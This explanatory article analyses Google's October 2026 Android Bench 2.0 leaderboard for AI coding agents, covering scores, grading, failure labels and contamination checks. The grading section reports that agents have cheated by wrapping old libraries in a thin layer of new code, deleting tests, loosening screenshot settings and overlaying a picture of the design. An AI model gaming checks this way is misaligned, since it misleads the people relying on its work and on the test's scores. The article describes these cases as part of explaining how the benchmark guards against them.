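# The October 2026 Android Bench results for AI coding models

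## What Google published on 26 October 2026

Android Bench is Google's public test of how well AI models write apps for Android, its operating system for phones, watches and other devices. Google gives each model the same set of programming jobs, checks the resulting apps and publishes the scores in a ranked table. On 26 October 2026 it added three models to the table. Claude Sonnet 5.5, made by the American company Anthropic, ranked first with a pass rate of 40.0%. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol came third with 29.3%, and Google's own new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 21.3%. Schoon (2026) reported Gemini's low ranking the same day on the technology site 9to5Google, in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon ranks well behind Claude and GPT-6*.

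Google explains on its *Android Bench 2.0* page that it runs the test because Android developers face problems that other coding benchmarks leave out. In its account of the method, Google addresses app developers, who can use the table to choose an AI tool, and companies that build models, which get a score to improve against. Google also hopes to raise the general quality of Android apps by rewarding the ways of structuring them that it recommends. It wants good Android apps whichever model is used to write them, but it also has its own models in the test.

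The first version of the test appeared early in 2026 and soon became too easy. It had 100 small tasks, with a median change of 32 lines of code in one or two files, and the best models eventually passed about 90% of them. The top score in the last results for that version, dated 11 August, is 91.8%. Because scores this high did little to distinguish strong models, Google released Android Bench 2.0 on 17 September, a release covered in *Android Bench 2.0 focuses on long-horizon tasks, agent evaluations* (Li, 2026). The new version has 30 tasks, which Google estimates would each typically take a mid-level or senior developer days or weeks. One is to add a map and location features to a food delivery app. Another is to move the password manager Bitwarden from one navigation library to its successor without changing what the app does. Scores on the two versions aren't comparable, so a 40.0% on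 the second is not a decline from a 91.8% on the first.

### The terms in the table

A *run* is one attempt by one model at one task. A model can write different code each time it attempts the same task, so Google gives most models five runs at each task, for a total of 150 runs.

The table ranks the models by *pass rate*, which is the share of runs that met every requirement of the task, averaged over the 30 tasks. Sonnet 5.5's 40.0% comes to 60 passes in 150 runs, and Argon's 21.3% comes to 32.

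The *completion rate* measures how close runs came to a complete solution on average, counting the ones that failed. It can sit very far from the pass rate. When GPT-6.1 Sol had to rebuild a Bitcoin wallet app as a native Android app, its five runs averaged 99% complete and none of them passed. (Automated tests do most of the grading, with an AI model judging the look of the screens.)

A *coding agent* is the software that lets a model read files, run commands and edit code. Anthropic's is Claude Code, OpenAI's is Codex, and Google used its Antigravity SDK for the Gemini models. Google paired nearly every model with an agent from the model's own maker, so each row is a score for a model and an agent together.

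*Reasoning effort* is a setting for how much a model works on a problem before finishing. The table has three labels for it (default, high and max), which Google first published on 26 October. The models did not all run at the same setting, which matters for both their scores and the cost of running them.

Google reports time and cost per *full benchmark run*, meaning one pass through all 30 tasks. Dividing by 30 gives the average per task, which was a little under two and a half hours and about $52 for Sonnet 5.5, and 53 minutes and just over $3 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

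The *confidence interval* is the range in which a model's score would probably fall if Google repeated the test with similar tasks.

### The October table

These are the eleven rows for 26 October, from Google's *Leaderboard Archive* (2026), with the effort setting in brackets after each model's name.

| Place | Model | Coding agent | Pass rate (%) | Confidence interval (%) | Completion rate (%) | Hours | Cost ($) |
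|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (max) | Claude Code | 40.0 | 24.0–56.0 | 80.9 | 70.7 | 1,574.9 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | Claude Code | 37.3 | 22.0–52.0 | 85.6 | 56.6 | 1,150.3 |
| 3 | GPT-6.1 Sol (max) | Codex | 29.3 | 15.3–42.7 | 82.8 | 26.6 | 99.5 |
| 4 | GPT-6 Astra (high) | Codex | 28.0 | 13.3–42.0 | 82.2 | 7.9 | 375.7 |
| 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 (high) | Claude Code | 22.7 | 10.7–36.0 | 82.4 | 22.2 | 492.6 |
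| 6 | Gemini 4 Argon (high) | Antigravity SDK | 21.3 | 10.0–33.3 | 81.8 | 52.8 | 267.6 |
| 7 | Qwen3.8 Max (default) | Qwen Coder | 12.5 | 4.2–21.7 | 75.0 | 45.4 | 258.4 |
| 8 | Kimi K3 (max) | Kimi Code | 12.0 | 3.3–22.0 | 72.8 | 66.2 | 418.3 |
| 9 | GPT-6 Luna (default) | Codex | 10.7 | 4.0–17.3 | 53.2 | 6.2 | 5.3 |
| 10 | Gemini 3.8 Flash (default) | Antigravity SDK | 8.0 | 3.3–13.3 | 47.4 | 12.1 | 34.5 |
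| 11 | Gemini 3.7 Flash (default) | Antigravity SDK | 7.3 | 1.3–14.7 | 50.1 | 9.9 | 26.0 |

Anthropic has three of the top five places and OpenAI has the other two. Two Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, come after Argon, following a drop of nearly nine points. The intervals are wide, and Argon's overlaps with those of all five models above it, so the exact order is uncertain.

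The top six models differ more in pass rate, which ranges from 21.3% to 40.0%, than in completion rate, which ranges from 80.9% to 85.6%. Sonnet 5.5, the winner, has the lowest completion rate of the six. On average, Argon's runs completed about as much of the work as those of the models ranked above it, but they finished all of it less often.

Qwen's score of 12.5% would require 18.75 passes in 150 runs, which is impossible. Fifteen passes in 120 runs would give 12.5%, so Google's average for Qwen probably uses four runs per task.

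The results for Claude Opus 5.5, which was already on the board, had also changed. In a copy of Google's *Android Bench 2.0* from before the update, it led with a score of 32.7%, a cost of $215.4 for a full benchmark run and a time of 15.2 hours. By 26 October its score was 37.3%, its cost $1,150.3 and its time 56.6 hours. That looks like a fresh set of runs at a higher effort setting, though Google didn't mention one in its log entries for 26 October. With its earlier score, Opus 5.5 would still have been second, but with a narrower lead over GPT-6.1 Sol.

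### Fifth or sixth

Argon was sixth, with five models above it in Google's archived table, though several news reports put it fifth. HelenTech's *最新 Android Bench、Gemini 4 Argon は 6 位* (2026), a Japanese report of 27 October that reproduced the table, also puts it sixth in its headline. Schoon's description, "well behind", is accurate whether Argon was fifth or sixth.

As early as 1:03 a.m. Cairo time on 27 October, *نموذج «جيمناي» الأحدث من جوجل يحتل المركز الخامس في اختبار أندرويد للبرمجة* (الكيلاني, 2026), on the Arabic-language site El Badil, wrongly ranked Argon fifth. Two Chinese stories followed on 28 October. *谷歌更新Android Bench* (凤凰网, 2026) was written by the news site IT Home and ran on the portal ifeng, and *谷歌更新 Android Bench 榜单* (杨, 2026) ran on the site DoNews.

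The three reports that place Argon fifth almost certainly share an origin, so their agreement adds little evidence. The two Chinese stories match nearly word for word. All three reports give Argon's cost as $267.70, where Google's archive has $267.6, and all three mention Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Fable 5.1 but omit GPT-6 Astra, which was fourth. Argon does come fifth if Astra is left out, which is probably how the mistake arose. Astra was already on the earlier copy of the board, at 28.0%, so the reporters could have seen it.

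"Fifth" would be correct only by completion rate, where Argon ranks fifth of the eleven. Sonnet 5.5 is sixth on that measure, but all three stories put it first, so they were plainly ranking by pass rate.

The same three stories also got the list of new models wrong, counting GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 among the day's additions. Google's log shows that it archived both models that day, as HelenTech correctly reported. Google added three other models. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 were already on the earlier copy of the leaderboard, where GPT-6 Sol scored 18.0% and Claude Sonnet 5 scored somewhere below Gemini 3.7 Flash's 7.3%.

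The El Badil article also wrongly attributes Argon's pass rate, completion rate and cost to Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 22.7% and cost $492.6. The summary line on the DoNews page incorrectly places Argon last on its debut, although five models finished below it.

### The three models in the news

Claude Sonnet 5.5 is Anthropic's successor to Claude Sonnet 5, and its first results on the board date from 26 October. Anthropic introduced the Sonnet name in 2024 for the middle of three model sizes, between the smaller Haiku and the larger Opus. It is therefore slightly surprising that a Sonnet is ahead of an Opus from the same generation, though the lead is only four passes in 150 runs.

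GPT-6.1 Sol, OpenAI's replacement for GPT-6 Sol, was also added to the leaderboard on 26 October. It scored eleven points more than its predecessor and cost about $6 more per full benchmark run. An article on 凤凰网 called it perhaps the most noteworthy of the new entries because of its low cost. The first-placed model cost almost sixteen times as much.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon was already in the news by 1 October, when 9to5Google published *Gemini 4 Argon must reverse Google's AI inertia* (Bader, 2026). According to 杨, soon after Google announced the model, people inside the company said it had trouble with some programming tasks, while Google defended its abilities.

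The October result fits that complaint when Google is compared with other companies, but the table that brought it bad headlines also showed a large improvement for developers choosing among Gemini models. Google's best entry on the earlier copy of the board was Gemini 3.8 Flash, which passed 12 of 150 runs (8.0%). Argon had 32 passes, more than two and a half times as many.

### The board since October

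Google added GPT-6.1 Terra, Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 4 November, and Gemini 4 Carbon, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Meta's Muse Wonder on 11 November, which brought the table to 17 rows. No existing score changed. Sonnet 5.5 still led, followed by Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, but three of the new models scored higher than Argon, which fell to ninth.

| Place on 11 November | New model | Pass rate (%) | Completion rate (%) | Hours | Cost ($) |
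|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | GPT-6.1 Terra (max) | 28.7 | 81.1 | 18.7 | 178.3 |
| 6 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (max) | 24.0 | 82.3 | 27.4 | 317.4 |
| 7 | Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 23.3 | 83.7 | 31.0 | 183.6 |
| 10 | Claude Haiku 5.5 (max) | 20.7 | 74.3 | 22.9 | 191.4 |
| 11 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (high) | 17.3 | 71.2 | 12.0 | 9.9 |
| 12 | Muse Wonder (max) | 13.3 | 74.6 | 14.4 | 271.9 |

Argon fell three places, but the drop is easy to overinterpret because scores in the middle of the table are close. Kimi K3.1 Pro, in sixth place, passed 36 runs and Argon passed 32. Carbon, now the highest-placed Google model, passed 35. It used the same agent and effort setting as Argon, but took 31.0 hours instead of 52.8 and cost about two-thirds as much. The savings in time and money are a clearer difference between the two Google models than Carbon's three extra passes.

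Kimi K3.1 Pro is also the highest-ranked entry with open weights, which anyone can download. It doubled Kimi K3's score of 12.0% and cost less. DeepSeek's model scored within four points of Argon for under $10.

In late November, the newest table in Google's archive was still the one from 11 November. It had no results for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer versions of two models in the October top five.

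## How a task is set and graded

### Version 1.0

Google published the first Android Bench results on 5 March 2026. Its own Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the nine models with 72.4%, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with 66.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model that Google included as a baseline, scored 16.1%.

The 100 tasks in this version were repairs that developers had already made to real Android software. On GitHub, a code-sharing website, developers propose changes to a project by submitting a *pull request*, a set of edits for the project's maintainers to review and merge. Google started from 38,989 pull requests. An automated filter kept those from the last three years that the maintainers had merged, that fixed a reported problem and that came with tests. It excluded projects with fewer than 500 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark). Reviewers then checked that the code compiled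 and that the description gave a model enough information, and an Android specialist decided whether the task was complex enough to include. If a good candidate lacked tests or a clear description, Google's team wrote them.

This process favoured small repairs. The original developers had changed fewer than 27 lines in 46% of the tasks, and the largest task involved 435 lines.

A model received a description of the problem and the project's code, and had to write a fix. The benchmark then ran tests to check whether the fix worked. According to daily.dev's *Elevating AI-assisted Android development and improving LLMs with Android Bench*, which summarises Google's launch post, these were unit tests or instrumentation tests. A unit test checks one piece of code in isolation, while an instrumentation test runs the app on a real or virtual device.

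Because the tasks come from merged pull requests, the original answers are already on the internet, and a model may have seen them in training. Google put a *canary string* in its task files, a distinctive run of characters that lets AI companies find those files and leave them out of their training data. This works only if the companies choose to filter, and it doesn't cover the original pull requests, which are on GitHub without the string. Google's team also read records of successful runs to check that the models had really fixed the problem. This can expose a model that games the tests, but it may not distinguish a model that remembered the fix from one that worked it out.

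### Why Google replaced it

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was leading by early May with 74.0%, and on 8 July Claude Fable 5 led with 84.5%. By 11 August four models were above 90%. Better models probably account for most of the rise, though Google also changed the agent software in July, and GPT-5.5's score rose from 74.0% to 80.2% between the June and July tables.

Google gives two reasons for starting again besides the high scores and the small size of the tasks. Version 1.0 marked each attempt only as a pass or a fail, which would hide progress on a long task. Its checks also ran from a command line and did not cover the app's appearance, so a fix could pass even if it left the app looking wrong.

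### The 30 tasks in version 2.0

In its 16 September announcement, Google says the new tasks would take an engineer several days or even a week, slightly less than the estimate on its methodology page. Google doesn't explain on that page how it arrived at its estimate, or say whether any developer has been timed doing the tasks.

The leaderboard sorts the tasks into four types. The sizes below are Google's figures for the typical change.

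| Type | Tasks | What the agent has to do | Typical size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migration | 13 | Move an existing app to another library, language or interface system without changing what it does | 200–8,200 lines in 5–294 files |
| App creation | 10 | Build a new app, or a large part of one | 1,200–5,500 lines in 20–70 files |
| New feature | 5 | Add something to an existing app, such as video playback | 400–2,200 lines in 4–60 files |
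| App conversion | 2 | Rebuild a cross-platform app as a native Android app | The whole interface, navigation and data storage |

Nine of the ten app creation tasks are parts of Food Vibes, a food delivery app that exists only inside Google. The tenth is a book search app.

The methodology page has slightly different numbers, with nine app creations and six new features. Google may have counted the book app as a new feature there. But the page also mentions a home screen widget and a feature for watches, neither of which is among the leaderboard's 30 tasks, so it may describe a slightly different set.

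Google says expert Android engineers reviewed every instruction and every set of tests in nine rounds, but it doesn't name the people who wrote the tasks or say whether they work for Google. The reviewers looked for instructions that revealed so much of the code's structure that the agent only had to copy it, and for tests that required something the instructions didn't mention. In each round, Google tried the tests on solutions from Claude, GPT and Gemini models, and rewrote any test so rigid that it failed working code. Using models from three companies was sensible, since tests tuned only on Gemini's solutions might have penalised other approaches.

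### What the agent gets

Every run starts in a new *container*, an isolated software environment, so nothing carries over from earlier attempts. The machine has at least 16 processors, 72 GB of memory and 500 GB of storage so it can build large apps and run a virtual Android phone.

The agent gets written instructions and, for an existing app, the source code. For Food Vibes it gets pictures of the design. Google either withholds the grading tests until the agent has finished or restores them from a clean copy, so the agent can't affect its grade by changing them. The apps connect to imitation servers on the same machine, and software simulates hardware such as cameras and Bluetooth devices, so a run can't show how an app would handle a bad connection.

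Google doesn't say whether the agents can use the internet, but it checks the records of their work for lookups of outside code, which suggests that at least some can. It also doesn't give a time limit, though it lists timeouts among the technical faults that can spoil a run.

### One run, from instruction to verdict

In the Bitwarden task, the agent has to move the password manager from Navigation 2 to Navigation 3, two generations of a Google library that handles movement between an app's screens. An app has to keep a history of opened screens, called the *back stack*, so that the back button leads to the right place.

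In Navigation 2, the library manages the back stack. The developer gives it a map of the app's screens, and the app's code uses a controller to open one. In Navigation 3, the app holds the back stack as an ordinary list. Adding an entry opens a screen, removing the last entry goes back, and the library displays screens based on the list. Upgrading therefore requires rewriting the code that used the old controller, not just changing a version number. In Bitwarden, this work spans 233 files.

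The agent starts with Bitwarden's code and an instruction to move the app to the new navigation library. Google hasn't published the instruction's wording. The agent reads the code, rewrites the navigation and tries to build the app. Google reports that the differences between the two libraries cause cascades of compile errors, and that models have seen few examples of the new library in training. The agent works through the errors until it decides it has finished.

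Grading begins with the build. If the app doesn't compile, the run scores zero.

If the app does compile, instrumentation tests operate it on a virtual phone. Across the benchmark, these tests press buttons and check what happens, check whether the app saved the right data in its database, and monitor what it sends to other apps and servers. Google avoids writing unit tests for version 2.0 because they depend on how the code is arranged internally, and the agent is free to arrange it differently. The project's existing tests also run, to check whether the agent broke something that used to work.

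Other checks examine the code for cheating and for whether it meets the written requirements, such as which version of a library the app must use. Google says it has seen agents cheat on migrations by leaving the old library in place and wrapping a thin layer of new code around it. It says it has also seen them delete tests, loosen the settings for comparing screenshots, and cover the screen with a picture of the finished design.

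The last part of the grading is visual. A script goes through the app and saves an image of each screen and a list of the elements on it. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash then compares these with reference versions and gives a score from 0 to 1. Google uses an AI model because strict pixel comparison doesn't work. The clock, the battery icon and small differences in how fonts are drawn can change up to 47.5% of the pixels on a correct screen.

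In trials covering 360 runs, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same score each time it judged the same work. The trials don't show whether those scores were accurate, and Google reports no comparison with human judges. Gemini is also a Google model grading the work of Google's competitors. The risk of favouritism seems fairly small, because the judge compares each app with a fixed reference rather than choosing between companies, and Google's own models haven't done especially well.

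Google hasn't published which of these checks apply to the Bitwarden task, or how much each one counts. In one attempt Google describes, Claude Opus 5 reworked more than 200 files and all the tests passed, but it left out the animations that play as a screen closes, which made the app stutter visibly. The attempt scored 95% and failed. Claude Sonnet 5.5, the leader in October, also averaged 95% on this task, and none of its five runs passed.

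### How a run can be 95% complete and still fail

The completion rate starts as a weighted average of up to four marks, which measure whether the app works, whether its old functions still work, whether it meets the written requirements, and whether it looks right. The weights vary by task. Visual marks count for more when the task is to create an interface, and functional tests count for more when the task is to restructure an app.

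Google reports the marks for one attempt to convert an app from Flutter, a cross-platform framework, to native Android. The app had no existing Android tests, so there were only three marks.

| Part of the grade | Mark | Weight | Share of total weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks right | 0.829 | 1.0 | 66.7% | 0.553 |
| Works | 1.000 | 0.3 | 20.0% | 0.200 |
| Meets written requirements | 1.000 | 0.2 | 13.3% | 0.133 |
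| Total | | 1.5 | 100% | 0.886 |

This run was 88.6% complete. It got full marks for function and the written requirements, and lost points only on appearance. It failed because a run passes only with a perfect score of 1.0. It would also have failed with a visual mark of 0.925, which would have made it 95% complete. A missing animation therefore lowers the pass rate as much as a missing screen does.

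Google then multiplies the average by any penalties. The multiplier is zero for code that doesn't compile, for cheating, and for reusing the original Flutter or JavaScript files in what should be a native app. Using an obsolete programming method halves the score.

Because of these penalties, the completion rate can understate how much of the work a model finished. An app that fails to compile over one typing error gets the same zero as an app that the agent never started. In the visual check, if the first navigation button is missing, the script can't reach the screens behind it, so the run loses the marks for those screens even if they are perfect.

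### From runs to a pass rate

Sonnet 5.5's results in October were as follows.

| Runs passed at a task | Number of tasks | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 4 | 20 |
| 4 of 5 | 9 | 36 |
| 3 of 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 of 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 60 |

Dividing the 60 passes by 150 runs gives the same 40.0% as averaging the pass rates of the 30 tasks, because every task has five runs. If some runs are missing, the two methods can give different results, because Google averages only completed runs.

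Sonnet 5.5's 40% pass rate is the share of its attempts that passed. It passed half of the tasks at least once, but only four (13%) every time. For a developer who plans to ask once and use the result, 40% is the relevant figure, at least for tasks like these. A developer who can try several times and recognise a good result would do better.

### The four failure reasons

For each task, Google reports how many runs failed and gives one of four short reasons. The methodology page explains only one of these reasons.

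*Failed the build* is the one that Google explains. The code didn't compile, so there was no app to test.

Google does not define *failed tests*. The label most naturally means that at least one automated test found a fault, but it may be broader. Google says Opus 5's 95% attempt at the Bitwarden move passed all its tests, yet Google's table for 17 September lists all five of Opus 5's runs at that task as *failed tests*. Either the label also covers visual faults, or the attempt Google described wasn't one of the five.

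*Failed validation* has no definition either. It probably relates to appearance, since it is most common in the Food Vibes tasks, where the agent works from pictures. But appearance can't be the only factor. All five of Gemini 3.8 Flash's runs failed validation when it had to replace the library that connects the internal parts of a news app, which has little effect on how the app looks. Also, the usual reason for failing the two app conversions is "failed tests", even though appearance made up two-thirds of the grade in Google's own conversion example. "Validation" may also include the checks for written requirements and cheating.

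*Missed required test results* is the least clear label. It could mean that a required test never produced a result, perhaps because the app crashed first. Some of the scores fit that reading. Claude Fable 5.1 passed four of its five runs at adding a camera feature and averaged 80% complete, so its other run, which has this label, must have scored about zero. But GPT-6.1 Terra averaged 98% on a task with four passes and one run with the same label, so that run scored around 90%, and the app was clearly working well enough for most of the grading to go ahead.

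Google's methodology page lists eleven kinds of model error, including giving up, editing the wrong part of the code and calling a function that doesn't exist. It also has separate categories for failures caused by the benchmark, such as a bad test or a broken virtual phone. The leaderboard doesn't use these categories, so a reader can see that a run failed its tests but not whether the model misunderstood the task, made a small mistake or ran into a faulty test.

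### How much harder version 2.0 is

Claude Sonnet 5 appears in the archived tables for both versions. On 8 July it scored 76.2% on version 1.0, ranking third out of 25 models. On 17 September it scored 6.7% on version 2.0 (10 passes in 150 runs), ranking ninth out of 11.

The model also ran with different agent software, but a fall this large must be mostly due to the new tasks. Sonnet 5 still had an average completion rate of 59.8% on them.

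Long tasks are hard to pass when every requirement must be met. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model has a 95% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It will meet 95% of the requirements on average, but all 20 only 36% of the time (0.95^20). Real requirements aren't independent, so the figure is only an illustration. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026), a test of building web products, shows the same gap. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the individual checks but produced a fully working product in at most 65% of attempts.

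### Could the models have seen the answers?

Twenty of the 30 tasks start from existing open-source apps, including Bitwarden, the messaging app Signal and the podcast player Pocket Casts. The models' training data very likely includes some of this code. That would be a problem mainly if the data also included the finished change, because Bitwarden's old code doesn't show how to move it to Navigation 3.

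Google says it chose migrations that the projects themselves hadn't made, so their code contained no answer to copy. The two apps to be converted had never had native Android versions. Food Vibes has never been public. Google also audits the agents' steps for signs that they looked up outside code.

This is much better protection than a canary string, but it isn't complete. Google doesn't say when it last checked the projects, which are still in development. If Signal's developers make one of these changes themselves, models trained afterwards could learn from it, and the task would become easier without any notice on the leaderboard. Google's description also covers only the original projects. Other programmers have published modified copies of popular apps, and one of those might contain a similar migration.

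The October results allow a rough check for memorization. If the models were relying heavily on remembered answers, they should do worse on Food Vibes, which they can't have seen, than on the open-source apps.

| Model | Food Vibes, passes in 45 runs | Open-source apps, passes in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22 (49%) | 37 (37%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 17 (38%) | 39 (39%) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8 (18%) | 33 (33%) |

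Only GPT-6.1 Sol did worse on Food Vibes than on the open-source apps. Opus 5.5 did about equally well on both, while Sonnet 5.5 did better on Food Vibes and would have a high score even without the open-source apps. The table therefore shows no general sign of memorised answers. This is weak evidence, though, because the Food Vibes tasks involve building screens from pictures and most of the others are migrations, and a model could easily be better at one than the other for reasons unrelated to memory.

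Private tasks can still leak. Google tests other companies' models through their providers' servers, so parts of the tasks leave Google each time. Google also trains models that compete on the leaderboard, and its methodology page doesn't describe any separation between the people who hold the tasks and the people who train Gemini. There is no evidence of a leak by either route, and any unfair advantage Gemini 4 Argon had didn't help it much.

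### What outsiders can check

Anyone can inspect the version 1.0 tasks on GitHub and on Harbor Hub, a site for sharing tests in a common format called Harbor. A developer who doubts a version 1.0 score can rerun the test. Google's *Evolving how LLMs are measured for Android* invited people to look through the tasks, suggest new ones and submit their own evaluations.

The tasks in version 2.0 are private, and Google says it is still working out how to make them available without letting them leak into training data. Outsiders can see the task names, each model's passes and completion rates, and brief failure reasons, but not the full instructions, the tests or the reference images.

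A developer could download Bitwarden and ask an agent to move it to Navigation 3, but would have to write the instruction and decide what counted as success. Even if the agent succeeded, that wouldn't show that Google had graded its own runs wrongly.

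## Where the models passed and failed

The eleven models in the October table were best at adding a feature to an existing app, and together they passed 39% of those runs. They passed 21% of their runs at migrations and 16% at app creation. They passed only two of their 108 runs at app conversion, both by Claude Opus 5.5. The passes below, for the six highest-ranked models, come from Google's results for each task.

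| Model | New features (25 runs) | App creation (50 runs) | Migrations (65 runs) | App conversions (10 runs) | Total (150 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16 | 23 | 21 | 0 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 13 | 17 | 24 | 2 | 56 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13 | 11 | 20 | 0 | 44 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 42 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 12 | 7 | 15 | 0 | 34 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 12 | 8 | 12 | 0 | 32 |

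Argon was competitive on new features, with one pass fewer than Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol and two more than Astra. It fell behind on the larger jobs. Sonnet 5.5 had nearly three times as many passes in app creation, and Opus 5.5 had twice as many in migrations.

Three of the five new features go into Now in Android, a news app that Google publishes as an example for developers. They are a video player, a picture-in-picture mode and a way to take a profile photo with the camera. The fourth makes the Droidcon conference app accessible to people with disabilities, and the fifth reorganises a file manager. No model passed the fifth, so Sonnet 5.5's 16 passes came from 20 runs on the other four.

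The overall ranking can be a poor guide to performance on a single task. Gemini 3.7 Flash ranked last overall but passed the video player task four times out of five, as often as Sonnet 5.5. GPT-6.1 Sol and Astra failed it every time, with an average score of 88% each. Google describes an attempt by Astra, also scoring 88%, in which the video kept playing after the user scrolled past it. GPT-6.1 Sol probably made the same mistake. The older GPT-5.6 Sol passed all five of its runs in September.

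Google's methodology page lists fresh code as easier for models than old code. Argon's completion rate fits this pattern, averaging about 81% on the Food Vibes tasks and 75% on migrations, but its pass rate was 18% on both.

### The migrations

Most of the migrations replace one library (ready-made code for a common job) with another, and the models' success depended heavily on the libraries involved.

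Two of the easier migrations were moving the podcast player Pocket Casts from Retrofit to Ktor and rewriting Signal's image-loading code from Java into Kotlin, the programming language Google recommends for Android. Retrofit and Ktor are libraries for exchanging data with a server. Retrofit is a long-established choice on Android, while Ktor also works on other systems. Google says these migrations were easier because the same change repeats in every file, and models can apply it consistently across 75 to 125 files.

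*Hilt* and *Koin* are libraries for dependency injection, in which each part of an app receives the objects it needs instead of creating them. Hilt checks these connections when the developer builds the app, so a missing one stops the build, while Koin looks for them when the app is running. Google says that agents moving an app from Hilt to Koin often forgot a connection, so the app built without an error but crashed later.

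One task is to move the Now in Android app's stored settings and database to Kotlin Multiplatform, which lets developers share Kotlin code between Android, iPhones and other systems. Opus 5.5 passed all five runs and GPT-6.1 Sol passed two, but no other model has passed any.

The hardest group was the six migrations, out of 13, that move screens from XML to *Compose*, Google's current toolkit for building an app's screens. The top six models passed 13 of 180 runs (7%) on these, against 95 of 210 (45%) on the other seven migrations. Older apps describe each screen's layout in an XML file and use separate code to fill it in and update it. With Compose, the developer writes the whole screen in Kotlin, and the screen redraws when the data changes.

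The table shows the eight migrations that at least one of these four models passed.

| Migration | App | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-panel layout for settings | Bitwarden | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| Retrofit to Ktor | Pocket Casts | 3/5 | 4/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| Java to Kotlin | Signal | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| XML to Compose: edit-profile screens | Signal | 4/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
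| Hilt to Koin | Bitwarden | 4/5 | 0/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 |
| Kotlin Multiplatform | Now in Android | 0/5 | 5/5 | 2/5 | 0/5 |
| XML to Compose: phone number entry | Signal | 0/5 | 0/5 | 1/5 | 0/5 |
| XML to Compose: profile creation | Signal | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 1/5 |

Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 have similar totals here, 21 and 24, but they got them from different tasks. Of the two, only Sonnet passed the move to Koin (four times), and only Opus passed the move to Kotlin Multiplatform (every time). Both models come from the same company and ran with the same coding agent and effort setting. A developer who chose between them by overall score could easily pick the wrong one for a particular migration.

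### Where Sonnet 5.5's lead over Argon came from

Sonnet 5.5 passed 28 more runs than Argon. Half of that difference comes from Food Vibes, Google's private food delivery app, where Sonnet passed 22 of 45 runs and Argon passed 8. Neither model passed any run on four of the nine Food Vibes tasks.

| Food Vibes task | Sonnet 5.5 passes | Argon passes | Sonnet 5.5 completion (%) | Argon completion (%) |
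|---|---|---|---|---|
| User account | 5/5 | 2/5 | 100 | 96 |
| Navigation bar and search screen | 4/5 | 1/5 | 99 | 96 |
| Filters screen | 4/5 | 1/5 | 99 | 92 |
| Order tracking | 4/5 | 0/5 | 99 | 93 |
| Promotions and offers | 5/5 | 4/5 | 100 | 98 |

Argon's runs at these five tasks were about 95% complete on average, and Sonnet's were just over 99%. Because of that small gap, Argon passed only eight of its 25 runs, while Sonnet passed 22 of 25. Fifteen of Argon's 17 failures are labeled "failed validation", which probably refers to appearance in these tasks. Argon most likely built working screens that didn't quite match the design. Google hasn't published the screens, so nobody outside the company can see how noticeable the differences were.

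Sonnet gained another five runs of its lead over Argon by passing every run of the task that moves Signal from Java to Kotlin. Argon failed all five of its runs, four of which scored zero because the code didn't build. Its average was 19%, so the other run must have been well over 90% complete.

In Google's table for 11 November, the four Gemini models failed the same task in all 20 of their runs, while all 13 models from other companies passed it at least once. The result is awkward for Google, which recommends Kotlin to Android developers. The coding agent may be partly responsible, since the Gemini models were also the only ones using Google's Antigravity SDK.

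This task also accounts for five of the 12 passes that separated Argon from third-placed GPT-6.1 Sol in October. If Argon had passed all five runs, it would have scored 24.7% and finished fifth, ahead of Fable 5.1.

Signal's edit-profile screens account for four more runs. Sonnet passed four times and averaged 99% complete, while Argon never passed and averaged 93%.

The remaining differences are small. Sonnet gained four runs on new features, three on Bitwarden's move to Koin and one on a book search app. Argon regained two on Pocket Casts and one on Signal's profile creation screen. Only one other model, the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna, had passed the Signal task by November.

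Sonnet led on several kinds of work, but half of its margin came from one app, Food Vibes. The size of that margin is a good guide for other developers only if their work resembles building Food Vibes.

### Why Argon has the higher completion rate

On average, Argon completed 81.8% of the work and Sonnet 5.5 completed 80.9%. Almost all of the difference comes from the two app conversions. The original apps are Habo, a habit tracker written with Flutter, and BlueWallet, a Bitcoin wallet written with React Native, Meta's JavaScript framework for building an app for several systems.

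| Average completion rate | Sonnet 5.5 | Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Habo conversion | 21% | 95% |
| BlueWallet conversion | 0% | 91% |
| Other 28 tasks | about 86% | about 81% |
| All 30 tasks | 80.9% | 81.8% |

Neither model passed a conversion, so these tasks didn't separate their pass rates. But they lost Sonnet 5.5 points relative to Argon in completion rate, enough to cancel its lead on the other tasks.

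Sonnet 5.5's 0% on BlueWallet may be misleading. Its much weaker predecessor, Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 59% on the same task and 80% on Habo. Google labeled all five of Sonnet 5.5's BlueWallet runs "failed tests" rather than "failed the build", so the code probably compiled. The runs may have been penalized for reusing the original app's JavaScript files, or the app may have failed at its first screen and kept the tests from reaching the others. In either case, Sonnet 5.5 could have rebuilt much of the wallet and still scored 0%.

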